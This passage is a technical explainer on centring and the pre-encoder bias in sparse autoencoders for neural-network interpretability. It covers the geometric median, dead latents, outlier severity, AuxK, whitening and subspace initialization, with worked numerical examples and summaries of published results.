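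Anthropic traced the shared direction to neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. If such a neuron's output is almost always 0 and its entry in b_d is 0.2, subtracting b_d gives the encoder −0.2 for that neuron on nearly every input. A weight of 0.5 on this neuron then lowers the latent's score by a constant 0.1, just as a lower encoder bias would. When training pushes a latent's value down, it therefore both lowers b_e and increases the weights on these neurons. Ordinary latents had similar weights on these neurons, but also had large weights on others.

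An earlier section described the same problem in probes, where a constant coordinate served as a substitute intercept and tilted the learned direction. Here the pre-encoder bias creates the constant coordinates. Encoder directions in such an SAE may look similar for reasons unrelated to what the latents detect. Anthropic attributed the useless latents themselves to the sparsity penalty, not to the pre-encoder bias.

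### The geometric median

Bricken and colleagues started b_d at the geometric median of the dataset. This is the point m that minimises the sum of distances to all the data points,

Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖,

whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, the median is 3 and the mean is 20. The distances from 3 add up to 91, compared with 140 from 20. The squared distances add up to 7,575 from 3 and 6,130 from 20.

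The mean and the geometric median differ in how much weight they give distant points. The differences xᵢ − m add up to zero when m is the mean, so a point ten times as far away counts ten times as much. The geometric median depends only on the direction of each difference, so every point counts equally. Changing the 90 to 9,000 would raise the mean to 1,802 and leave the median at 3.

In higher dimensions the geometric median generally has no closed formula. The standard method for finding it is an iteration that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

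1. Start from a guess m, such as the mean.
2. Calculate the distance from m to each data point.
3. Replace m with a weighted average of the data points, in which each point's weight is 1 divided by its distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until m hardly moves.

In symbols, one round is

m_new = Σ (xᵢ / ‖xᵢ − m‖) / Σ (1 / ‖xᵢ − m‖).

In the example, m starts at 20, so the distances are 19, 18, 17, 16 and 70. The number 90 gets less than a third of the weight of any other number, and m drops to 7.69. The next three rounds give 4.04, 3.93 and 3.87. Progress slows here because m is close to the data point 4, which gets nearly all the weight. After ten rounds m is 3.01. If m lands exactly on a data point, the formula divides by zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the distances.

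Bricken and colleagues do not explain why they preferred the geometric median to the mean. One plausible reason is that language models have massive activations at a few tokens, which can pull the mean away from almost all the other activations but have little effect on the geometric median. If an outlier coordinate stays near 1,000 on every input, the geometric median is also near 1,000 in that coordinate, so subtracting it removes the constant, as the SAE should.

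If all of an SAE's latents are inactive, the mean squared error is lowest when b_d is the mean, not the geometric median. Any other value adds its squared distance from the mean to the error. In the example, starting b_d at the geometric median of 3 instead of the mean of 20 raises the mean squared error by 17² = 289, from 1,226 to 1,515. Training can then change b_d, so the choice concerns robustness at the start of training rather than the final value.

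### Folding the pre-encoder bias into the encoder bias

A trained SAE with an encoder bias doesn't need to subtract b_d from its input at all. Multiplying out the encoder's score gives

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d).

An SAE that encodes x directly, with encoder bias b_e − W_e b_d, therefore has the same latents and reconstruction for every activation as one that subtracts b_d first. On the four-point dataset, suppose a latent has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.5, with b_d = (10, 0). The activation (11, 1) gives a score of (11 − 10) − 0.5 = 0.5. With b_d folded in, the bias is −10.5 and the score is 11 − 10.5 = 0.5. Each latent's bias changes in the same way as a probe's intercept does when the probe is fitted without centring.

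Google DeepMind used this identity in its large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, which contains more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents in its main release. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained with a pre-encoder bias and folded it in afterwards, so users don't need to subtract anything. They also divided activations by a constant C during training, to give them an average squared length of 1. Undoing both steps gives

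b_e′ = C b_e − C W_e b_d and b_d′ = C b_d.

Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a learned threshold, and they also multiply those thresholds by C. If C is 10, for example, the latent above would have b_d = (1, 0) and b_e = −0.05 during training. The formula then gives −0.5 − 10 = −10.5, as before.

In an SAE with a free encoder bias, the pre-encoder bias therefore adds no expressive power. If toy SAEs with encoder and decoder biases failed without it, the cause must have been training, not an inability to represent the data. Subtracting b_d could affect training in two ways. First, it lets one vector correct the scores of all latents. In the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, adjusting the 512 entries of b_d makes a correction that would otherwise require separate changes to 131,072 encoder biases. Second, if b_d starts at a good value,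 every latent responds from the first training step to deviations from typical activations. An SAE without the subtraction could start the same way, but only if its encoder biases were initialized to −W_e b_d.

The identity fails if the SAE has no encoder bias to absorb the term. This is the case for one design by OpenAI, in which only the k latents with the highest scores stay active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write its encoder as

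f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)).

Here the subtraction is the encoder's only offset, and removing it would change which latents are active. The offset is restricted because a single vector, with one number per input coordinate, determines the shifts of all the latents.

Gao and colleagues tested whether adding an encoder bias helps in this design, using autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The bias made no difference to the final reconstruction error. Training was slightly slower without it, though they suspect the encoder's learning rate may explain this. The result makes sense because the TopK rule adjusts the threshold for each activation, which makes separate thresholds for each latent less necessary. Both versions had a pre-encoder bias, so the experiment didn't test whether that bias helps.

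A tied bias also makes no sense when a network's input and output are different kinds of vector. A transcoder, for instance, predicts the output of a transformer's MLP (a block of neurons) from the MLP's input. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained their transcoders without a pre-encoder bias and kept the bias at the output.

### Practice from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic dropped the pre-encoder bias within six months of introducing it. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the encoder computes ReLU(W_e x + b_e), and both biases start at zero. The only preprocessing multiplies all activations by one constant, which doesn't centre them. The team also changed several other things, including the sparsity penalty and the starting weights, and did not test every decision separately. It generally adopted changes that lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at about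 the same loss, but it doesn't say which reason applied to dropping the pre-encoder bias.

Encoding x directly also removes the side effect reported in February, at least for neurons that are almost always inactive, because the encoder then receives values close to zero from them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used the same equations for sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents, trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet.

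Gao and colleagues, by contrast, kept the pre-encoder bias in June 2024 and initialized it to the geometric median of a sample of activations, following the 2023 recipe. They had less to gain from the median's robustness to outliers, because they first rescaled every activation to length 1. No two activations can be more than 2 apart after this rescaling, so a single one can't move the mean far. Gao and colleagues also subtracted the average of each activation's coordinates, but this doesn't remove the mean shared across activations, as explained in the discussion of LayerNorm.

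They note that if the scale of the activations doubles, b_d has to move twice as far during training, so in theory its learning rate should double too. In practice, they found that a very wide range of learning rates worked almost equally well. This may be partly because b_d already started near the right place, so the same range may not work for an SAE whose b_d starts at zero on data with a large mean.

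Two months later, Lieberum and colleagues started both biases at zero but kept the subtraction. Their encoder therefore received uncentred activations at the first step, as Anthropic's did, and the two designs differed only in how training could correct the offset.

By January 2025 Anthropic had moved the correction into the encoder bias. According to the January issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2025), the encoder still takes x directly as input and b_d still starts at zero. But before training, the team uses a sample of activations to set each latent's b_e so that the latent is active 10,000/m of the time, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, each starts out active on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 are active on any given input. The sparsity penalty then increases gradually throughout training.

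This method corrects for the shared mean without calculating it. In the four-point dataset, with a target rate of one half, a latent with weights (1, 0) gives scores of 11, 11, 9 and 9 before its bias, so a bias of −10 makes it active on two of the four points. A latent with weights (−1, 0) gives −11, −11, −9 and −9, and needs a bias of +10. With zero biases, the first latent would always be active and the second never. If the data shift by a vector c, the procedure changes latent i's bias by −wᵢ·c, the same correction as for a probe's intercept and in the folding identity. The procedure does not adjust the decoder, which still has to learn its constant from zero.

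Anthropic considers these starting values important for avoiding dead latents, but again did not test all its decisions extensively. The same setup includes a small penalty that gives inactive latents a training signal, which the team also found extremely helpful. Readers can't tell from its account how much each contributes.

Other researchers subtract the mean before training begins. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on an aircraft image classifier. Sharma subtracted the training-set mean from all activations, including those used for validation and later experiments, so that the latents would capture variation around the average activation instead of a shared offset. At the start of training, this has the same effect as a pre-encoder bias equal to the mean, but the subtracted vector stays fixed. The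 SAE's decoder bias can still learn a further shift in the reconstruction.

The table lists the reference point that the encoder starts from in each case.

| Work | Input to the encoder | Encoder's reference point at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | x − b_d | geometric median |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | x | zero |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | x − b_d | geometric median |
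| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | x − b_d, folded after training | zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | x | set separately for each latent by its encoder bias |
| Sharma, June 2026 | x − μ, with μ fixed | mean |

Published equations don't always show whether an SAE was trained with a pre-encoder bias. For example, *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an encoder for chat models without one, but the folding identity means that a trained SAE of this form could have been trained either way. Simon and colleagues describe earlier use of mean-centring as inconsistent and lacking a clear rationale. The record supports this description, since none of these reports gives figures comparing SAEs with and without the pre-encoder bias while keeping everything else the same. The closest to such a comparison are Simon and colleagues' experiments on centring, described in the next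 section.

### Reference points in reconstruction scores

The choice of reference point also affects how good an SAE appears to be. Suppose an SAE has learned only the mean of the four points, so it always outputs (10, 0). Its mean squared error is 2. The points' average squared length is 102, so the SAE seems to account for 98% of the data if we measure from zero, but 0% if we measure from the mean.

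Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. use the stricter measure. They divide the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean, so a constant output can't score better than 1.

The same problem arises when researchers put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. A common score compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zero. By this score, OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the performance. But replacing the residual stream with zero does so much damage that, as Gao and colleagues point out, even a poor reconstruction can score highly. They prefer to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performs like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

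### A separate bias for each token

A single offset removes only what all activations have in common. Activations of the same token also resemble one another, and the averages for different tokens are far apart. In GPT-2, as the first section showed, differences between tokens can be nearly as large as the shared mean. An SAE's latents still have to account for these differences after the SAE subtracts the mean.

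In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) found that many latents in a widely used set of SAEs mostly correspond to simple statistics of the input. They suspect this is caused by a strong imbalance in the training data and a lack of complex error signals. They give each token in the vocabulary its own bias vector, so that the latents only have to reconstruct what the token alone doesn't predict. They report significantly more interesting latents, and better reconstruction when few latents are active.

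A separate bias for each token can remove variance that a single shared bias cannot. Suppose one token has activations (11, 1) and (11, −1), and another has (9, 1) and (9, −1). Subtracting the shared mean, (10, 0), leaves an average squared length of 2. Subtracting each token's own mean, (11, 0) or (9, 0), leaves an average squared length of 1. The difference is the variance between the token means.

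Unlike the ordinary pre-encoder bias, a per-token bias adds expressive power, because it varies with the current token and no fixed encoder bias can absorb it. An ordinary SAE could imitate it only by using latents as token detectors, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens to detect. A latent in a tokenized SAE also describes how an activation differs from what is usual for that token, rather than from one reference point for all text, as in an ordinary SAE.

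## How a large activation mean produces dead latents

If an SAE starts training without subtracting the shared mean, most of its latents can be dead before the first step. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of networks and counted a latent as dead if it never activated on 100,000 test examples. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. They attribute these differences mainly to the mean activation.

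### A constant part and a varying part

If both biases start at zero, a latent with encoder weights w gives an activation x the score w·x. Writing x as μ + (x − μ) splits the score in two:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term, which Simon and colleagues call the shift, is the same for every input, while the second term, the signal, depends on the input. If the shift is negative and larger in magnitude than any signal, the score is never positive and the latent is dead. If the shift is positive and larger in magnitude than any signal, the latent is active on every input.

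The four-point dataset, with class 1 at (11, ±1) and class 0 at (9, ±1), shows both cases:

| Latent's weights | Raw scores, class 1 | Raw scores, class 0 | Centred scores, class 1 | Centred scores, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11, 11 | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| (−1, 0) | −11, −11 | −9, −9 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Subtracting the shared mean, (10, 0), makes an always-active latent and a dead one each active on exactly one class. The third latent is perpendicular to the mean, so centring doesn't affect it.

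Training starts from random weights, so a latent's weights can initially point in any direction. On the raw points, a latent is dead if its weights point within 84 degrees of (−1, 0), which covers 46% of all directions. Another 46% give a latent that is always active, and only 7% give one that is active on some points and inactive on others. On the centred points, every direction gives a latent of this third kind.

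### Outlier severity and the predicted death rate

Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where σ is the vector of standard deviations of the coordinates. For the four points, ‖μ‖ is 10 and ‖σ‖ is √2, so γ is about 7.1. From γ alone, they predict the share of latents that ReLU keeps at zero from the start:

1. Each latent's weights start as a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d.
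2. Across latents, the shift w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The signal typically has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Among N inputs, we expect one signal to exceed C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26.
4. A latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because then we expect no input to raise its score above zero.

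Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shift gives −C/γ, so

share dead from ReLU = Φ(−C/γ).

The dimension d cancels, which allows comparisons between networks of different widths. The number of test inputs has little effect on the predicted share. At γ = 8, it is 32% for 10,000 inputs and 28% for a million. The formula also works for the four points, although its derivation assumes many dimensions. With N = 4, C is 0.67 and the predicted share is 46%, the same as the share of directions found above.

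A TopK SAE has a stricter requirement, since a latent must also rank among the k highest scores out of n on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order. Nearly the same k latents then win on every input, and a latent has to reach the level that a share k/n of shifts exceeds. Replacing zero with this level gives

share that never reaches the top k ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ), where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

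This share includes the latents that are dead from ReLU. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42.

| γ | Dead from ReLU | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | approximation unreliable |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 40 | 46% | 99.0% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The ReLU limit is one half because random weights are equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it. The TopK limit is 1 − k/n because TopK selects the 64 latents best aligned with the mean for every input.

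The problem therefore arises mostly when the mean is much longer than the vector of standard deviations. Tuomi's measurements of Phi-2 give a γ of about 0.35 to 0.5, at which practically no latents should die with ReLU.

### Tests on synthetic and real activations

On synthetic data with a single outlier coordinate, the death rate always rose with γ and closely followed the ReLU formula. The TopK formula was accurate above a γ of about 3. Changing σ while holding μ fixed gave the same curves as changing μ, so μ and σ affect the death rate only through their ratio.

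Simon and colleagues then measured γ and the initial death rate for 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the death rate, which is 1 if both put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 for death from ReLU and 0.89 for death from TopK. They fitted no parameters to these data. The SAEs were randomly initialised, so the correlations don't directly predict how many latents are dead after training.

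These results required rescaling each activation to a standard length before calculating γ. Doubling an activation doubles all its scores without changing their signs or order, so differences in length don't affect which latents die. But a few very long activations can greatly increase σ and make γ look small. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, γ calculated from the raw activations had a correlation of −0.61 with the death rate across layers, because the layers with the worst outliers also had the most variable lengths.

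The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when the signal has heavy tails, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with the 4.26 expected from a normal distribution. Latents with moderately negative shifts therefore activate occasionally, although the formula counts them as dead. At γ = 8, using 8.0 in the formula would lower the predicted share of dead latents from 30% to 16%. The actual error was smaller, about 5–15% in the layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M where Simon and colleagues saw the effect most clearly. They recommend treating the formula as an upper bound in those layers.

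### Why training repairs the damage slowly

In principle, an SAE with a pre-encoder bias can fix the problem by learning the mean. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and its own weights and encoder bias receive no gradient, so other parameters have to change before it can activate. Which parameters have to change depends on how the latent died.

Latents that die because TopK selects others instead recover fairly quickly. The few selected latents come to reconstruct the mean, and then their values fall, which lowers the score needed to enter the top k. On synthetic data with γ = 20, this revived the dead latents within about 200,000 steps, even when Simon and colleagues froze the pre-encoder bias at its starting value.

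Latents with permanently negative scores recover only when the pre-encoder bias moves towards the mean. With the bias frozen, they stayed dead for the whole run. With a trainable bias, the speed depended on γ:

- For γ up to 5, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps.
- For γ near 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps.
- For γ of 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

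One reason is that, when the mean is large, a small change to a weight has more effect than the same change to a bias. If a coordinate is always near 1,000, a change of 0.01 in a latent's weight on it changes the score by 10. To match that coordinate, the bias has to move from 0 to 1,000. Simon and colleagues tested this with an optimiser that changes every parameter by the same amount at each step. Live latents learned the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. After a million steps, the bias had reached about 60% of a mean of length 10 and had barely moved towards a mean of length 200.

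Live latents also weaken the bias's gradient. At first every reconstruction lacks the mean, so every example pushes the bias in the same direction. Once live latents supply the mean, that shared error is mostly gone. At γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when Simon and colleagues froze all the weights, but only 87% after a million steps when they trained the weights too.

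The length of the mean therefore affects recovery even when γ is the same. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead in both. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

The frozen-bias result also suggests a risk in SAEs that encode x directly, such as Anthropic's April 2024 design, because their encoder has no shared vector that could move towards the mean. If the encoder biases start at zero, the ordinary loss should be unable to revive a latent whose score is negative on every input. In January 2025, Anthropic adopted starting biases that avoid this by making every latent active at a chosen rate at the start of training.

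### What AuxK does and does not fix

The usual remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an extra loss introduced in 2024 that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct whatever the main reconstruction missed. Gao and colleagues, who introduced it, found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents that used AuxK and initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder's. They also initialized the pre-encoder bias at the geometric median, so AuxK was not needed to correct a large offset.

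AuxK applies ReLU to the latents' scores first, so it gives no gradient to latents with negative scores. Simon and colleagues found that it doesn't speed up the learning of the bias either. It does prevent a side effect of the TopK recovery, in which some of the winning latents drop below zero and die as they reduce their values. At γ = 20, about one latent died this way for every two that recovered from the TopK competition. At γ = 30, the numbers were about equal, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed. In one layer of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share dead from TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead from ReLU rose by 76.

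AuxK stopped nearly all of these new deaths up to a γ of 20, but not at 30. Its effect on real models also varies with γ. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK and 25% with it. On the worst models, more than 75% were dead even with AuxK. Its effect also depends on the settings. On synthetic data with γ = 40, AuxK brought the death rate close to zero after about 800,000 steps in one experiment, but left more than 84% of latents dead in another at every learning rate except the highest.

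### Do always-active latents replace the offset?

The opposite of a dead latent is one that is active on a large share of inputs. While the bias is still short of the mean, such a latent can supply the difference. Suppose the bias has reached (8, 0) on the four points. A latent with weights (1, 0) then scores 3 on class 1 and 1 on class 0, so it is always active. Its value is the missing constant, 2, plus 1 for class 1 or minus 1 for class 0. Its dictionary entry points in the same direction as the bias.

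Trained SAEs contain latents that fit this description. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an early version of a study of such latents, reports that latents active on more than 10% of tokens have "uniquely high similarity with the SAE bias vector". We would expect this if some of them stood in for the offset.

The full study, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), suggests other explanations for many of the frequently active latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Such a pair can represent positions on both sides of a reference point, as the latents (1, 0) and (−1, 0) do on the centred four points, whereas a substitute for a constant would need only one latent. Sun and colleagues also identified what several groups of latents represent, including a token's position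 in the text, the first letter of the next token and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They explained less than half of the frequently active latents.

They also removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer frequently active latents. They conclude that the latents reflect the activations rather than an accident of training. However, the shared mean is also a property of the activations. If it lies partly along the removed directions, removing them also removes that part of the mean, so the result doesn't rule out that the latents were substituting for the offset. A more direct test would be to subtract only the mean, retrain, and count how many of these latents disappear.

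### What centring achieves

Simon and colleagues initialise the pre-encoder bias to the centre of the activations, which removes the shift from the first training step onward. In runs without AuxK, this cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

The extra latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7. All the SAEs used layer 24 of ESM3, with 16 latents active at a time.

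| Number of latents | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents. On synthetic data with known directions, centring raised the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one from 0.38 to 0.97. In both ESM3 and DINOv3, centred SAEs had more latents whose most strongly activating examples resembled one another.

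Rescaling activations does not replace centring. When Simon and colleagues applied LayerNorm and a fixed rescaling to ESM3 activations, the share of dead latents fell to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline. This is consistent with LayerNorm leaving the shared mean in place.

Centring helps little where γ is small. GPT-2 and Pythia showed little change after training, because their SAEs could already be trained to have almost no dead latents without it. Some GPT-2 layers still start with many dead latents. In layer 11, 33% of latents never reached the top k at the start of training, and centring reduced this to zero. Ordinary training seems able to fix such moderate cases.

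Centring also can't prevent deaths caused by training. Simon and colleagues trained a centred SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a strong sparsity penalty, and the share of dead latents rose from zero to about 80%. Too high a learning rate has a similar effect. Death rates can be misleading in SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents. On AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active at a time instead of the intended 64.

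### Geometric median or mean

On 15 of the 19 models, the mean and the geometric median of the activations are so close that the choice between them doesn't matter. On the other four, a few tokens with extremely long activations make the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. For each of these four models, the table shows the share of latents that are dead at the start, at the layer where the choice matters most.

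| Model and layer | Centred on the geometric median | Centred on the mean | No centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 0% | 89% | 55% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 0% | 88% | 35% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 0% | 92% | 58% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 2% | 59% | 88% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the mean is worse than subtracting nothing. This can happen with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 from the previous section. Their mean is 20, and subtracting it turns the four typical values into −19, −18, −17 and −16. This adds a large constant to ordinary inputs, so a latent with a weight of +1 responds only to the outlier. Subtracting the median, 3, leaves the typical values at −2, −1, 0 and 1, on both sides of zero.

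These results support Bricken and colleagues' choice of the geometric median in 2023. A trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme values) and the median of each coordinate worked about as well, so the important property is robustness to a few extreme tokens. The calculation also takes little compute. Simon and colleagues used only 500 tokens for it.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

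Centring failed on layer 14 of Evo1, a middle layer that Simon and colleagues chose to represent the model. It reduced the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Just 4 of the layer's 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, account for 99% of its variance.

A large difference in spread between coordinates kills latents through the TopK competition even if the mean is zero. Suppose the first coordinate is usually near +100 or −100, the second is usually near +1 or −1, and only one latent may be active at a time. On each input, one of the latents with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is selected with a score near 100. A latent with weights (0, 1) gets a positive score on half of the inputs, but that score is only about 1, so the latent is never selected. No offset can help, because an offset doesn't change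 the spread.

Simon and colleagues measure the concentration of variance by effective rank. They divide each principal component's variance by the total, calculate the entropy of these shares and take its exponential. If m components have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is m. Centring left many latents dead at the start only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of coordinates:

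| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of coordinates | Dead, raw | Dead, centred | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

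Centring can work even when the effective rank is low, as it did on the Stable Diffusion layer. Whitening worked in every case because it centres the data and then gives all directions the same variance. Scaling each coordinate separately to unit variance left 49% of latents dead on Evo1, because the coordinates were still strongly correlated. Partial whitening may be a reasonable compromise, since the death rate on Evo1 reached zero at about 60% of the full correction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

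### What whitening costs

If the SAE also measures its reconstruction error on whitened data, a direction with a thousandth of the original variance counts as much as any other, even if it contains mostly noise.

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) largely avoid this by whitening the encoder's input but converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before measuring its error. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening and compared them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Higher is better for every score in the table.

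| Test | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Switching off one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made individual latents better at predicting concepts in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but made reconstruction slightly worse. On the last two tests, only ReLU SAEs improved substantially, and even with whitening they scored below ordinary TopK SAEs. The changes for TopK SAEs on those two tests were not statistically significant.

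The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from subtracting the mean, because it had no centring-only condition. Simon and colleagues found that centring changes little on Pythia, so equalising the variances probably accounts for most of the gain. The two studies use whitening for different reasons, one to improve latents in ordinary language models and the other to revive dead latents in unusual layers.

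### Active Subspace Initialization

A method from August 2025 leaves the data alone and changes the SAE's starting weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, noticed that SAEs have many more dead latents on the outputs of attention layers than on the residual stream. Attention outputs also have a lower effective rank, about 60% of the number of coordinates compared with about 90%. Their Active Subspace Initialization (ASI) works as follows:

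1. Centre a sample of activations and find its main directions of variation.
2. Keep the top directions, 768 out of 4,096 by default.
3. Start with random decoder weights and project them onto these directions.
4. Copy the result to the encoder.

On attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and 50 active at a time, an ordinary TopK SAE had about 16,100 dead latents. AuxK reduced this to 55 and ASI to 4, and ASI also had the lowest reconstruction error. With a million latents, ASI alone left many dead. Wang and colleagues then combined it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent's running averages of past gradients only when the latent is active. The combination reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

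Wang and colleagues describe the link between low rank and dead latents as a correlation whose cause they haven't established. Rank doesn't fully explain the dead latents in their data. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634), but in SAEs of the same size with 32 active latents, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

The shared mean may have contributed to the ASI results. The SAEs encode x directly, and both biases start at zero, so any constant in the attention outputs shifts the scores. If the mean lies mostly outside the directions that ASI keeps, projecting the weights also removes most of w·μ. ASI would then work partly for the same reason as centring. Comparing ASI with centring on the same attention outputs could separate the two effects.

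ASI helps little on residual streams with nearly full rank. It also helps little if training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces their number, because the weights drift away from the chosen directions in the meantime.

On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that ASI substantially reduced the death rate only when they kept one or two directions. Every latent then starts on a single line or in a single plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary. The default of 768 directions is far too many for Evo1, where the effective rank is only about 3. The two papers' ranks aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues calculate theirs from standard deviations rather than variances, which gives higher numbers. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, Wang and colleagues' method gives 1.36 and Simon and colleagues' gives 1.06.
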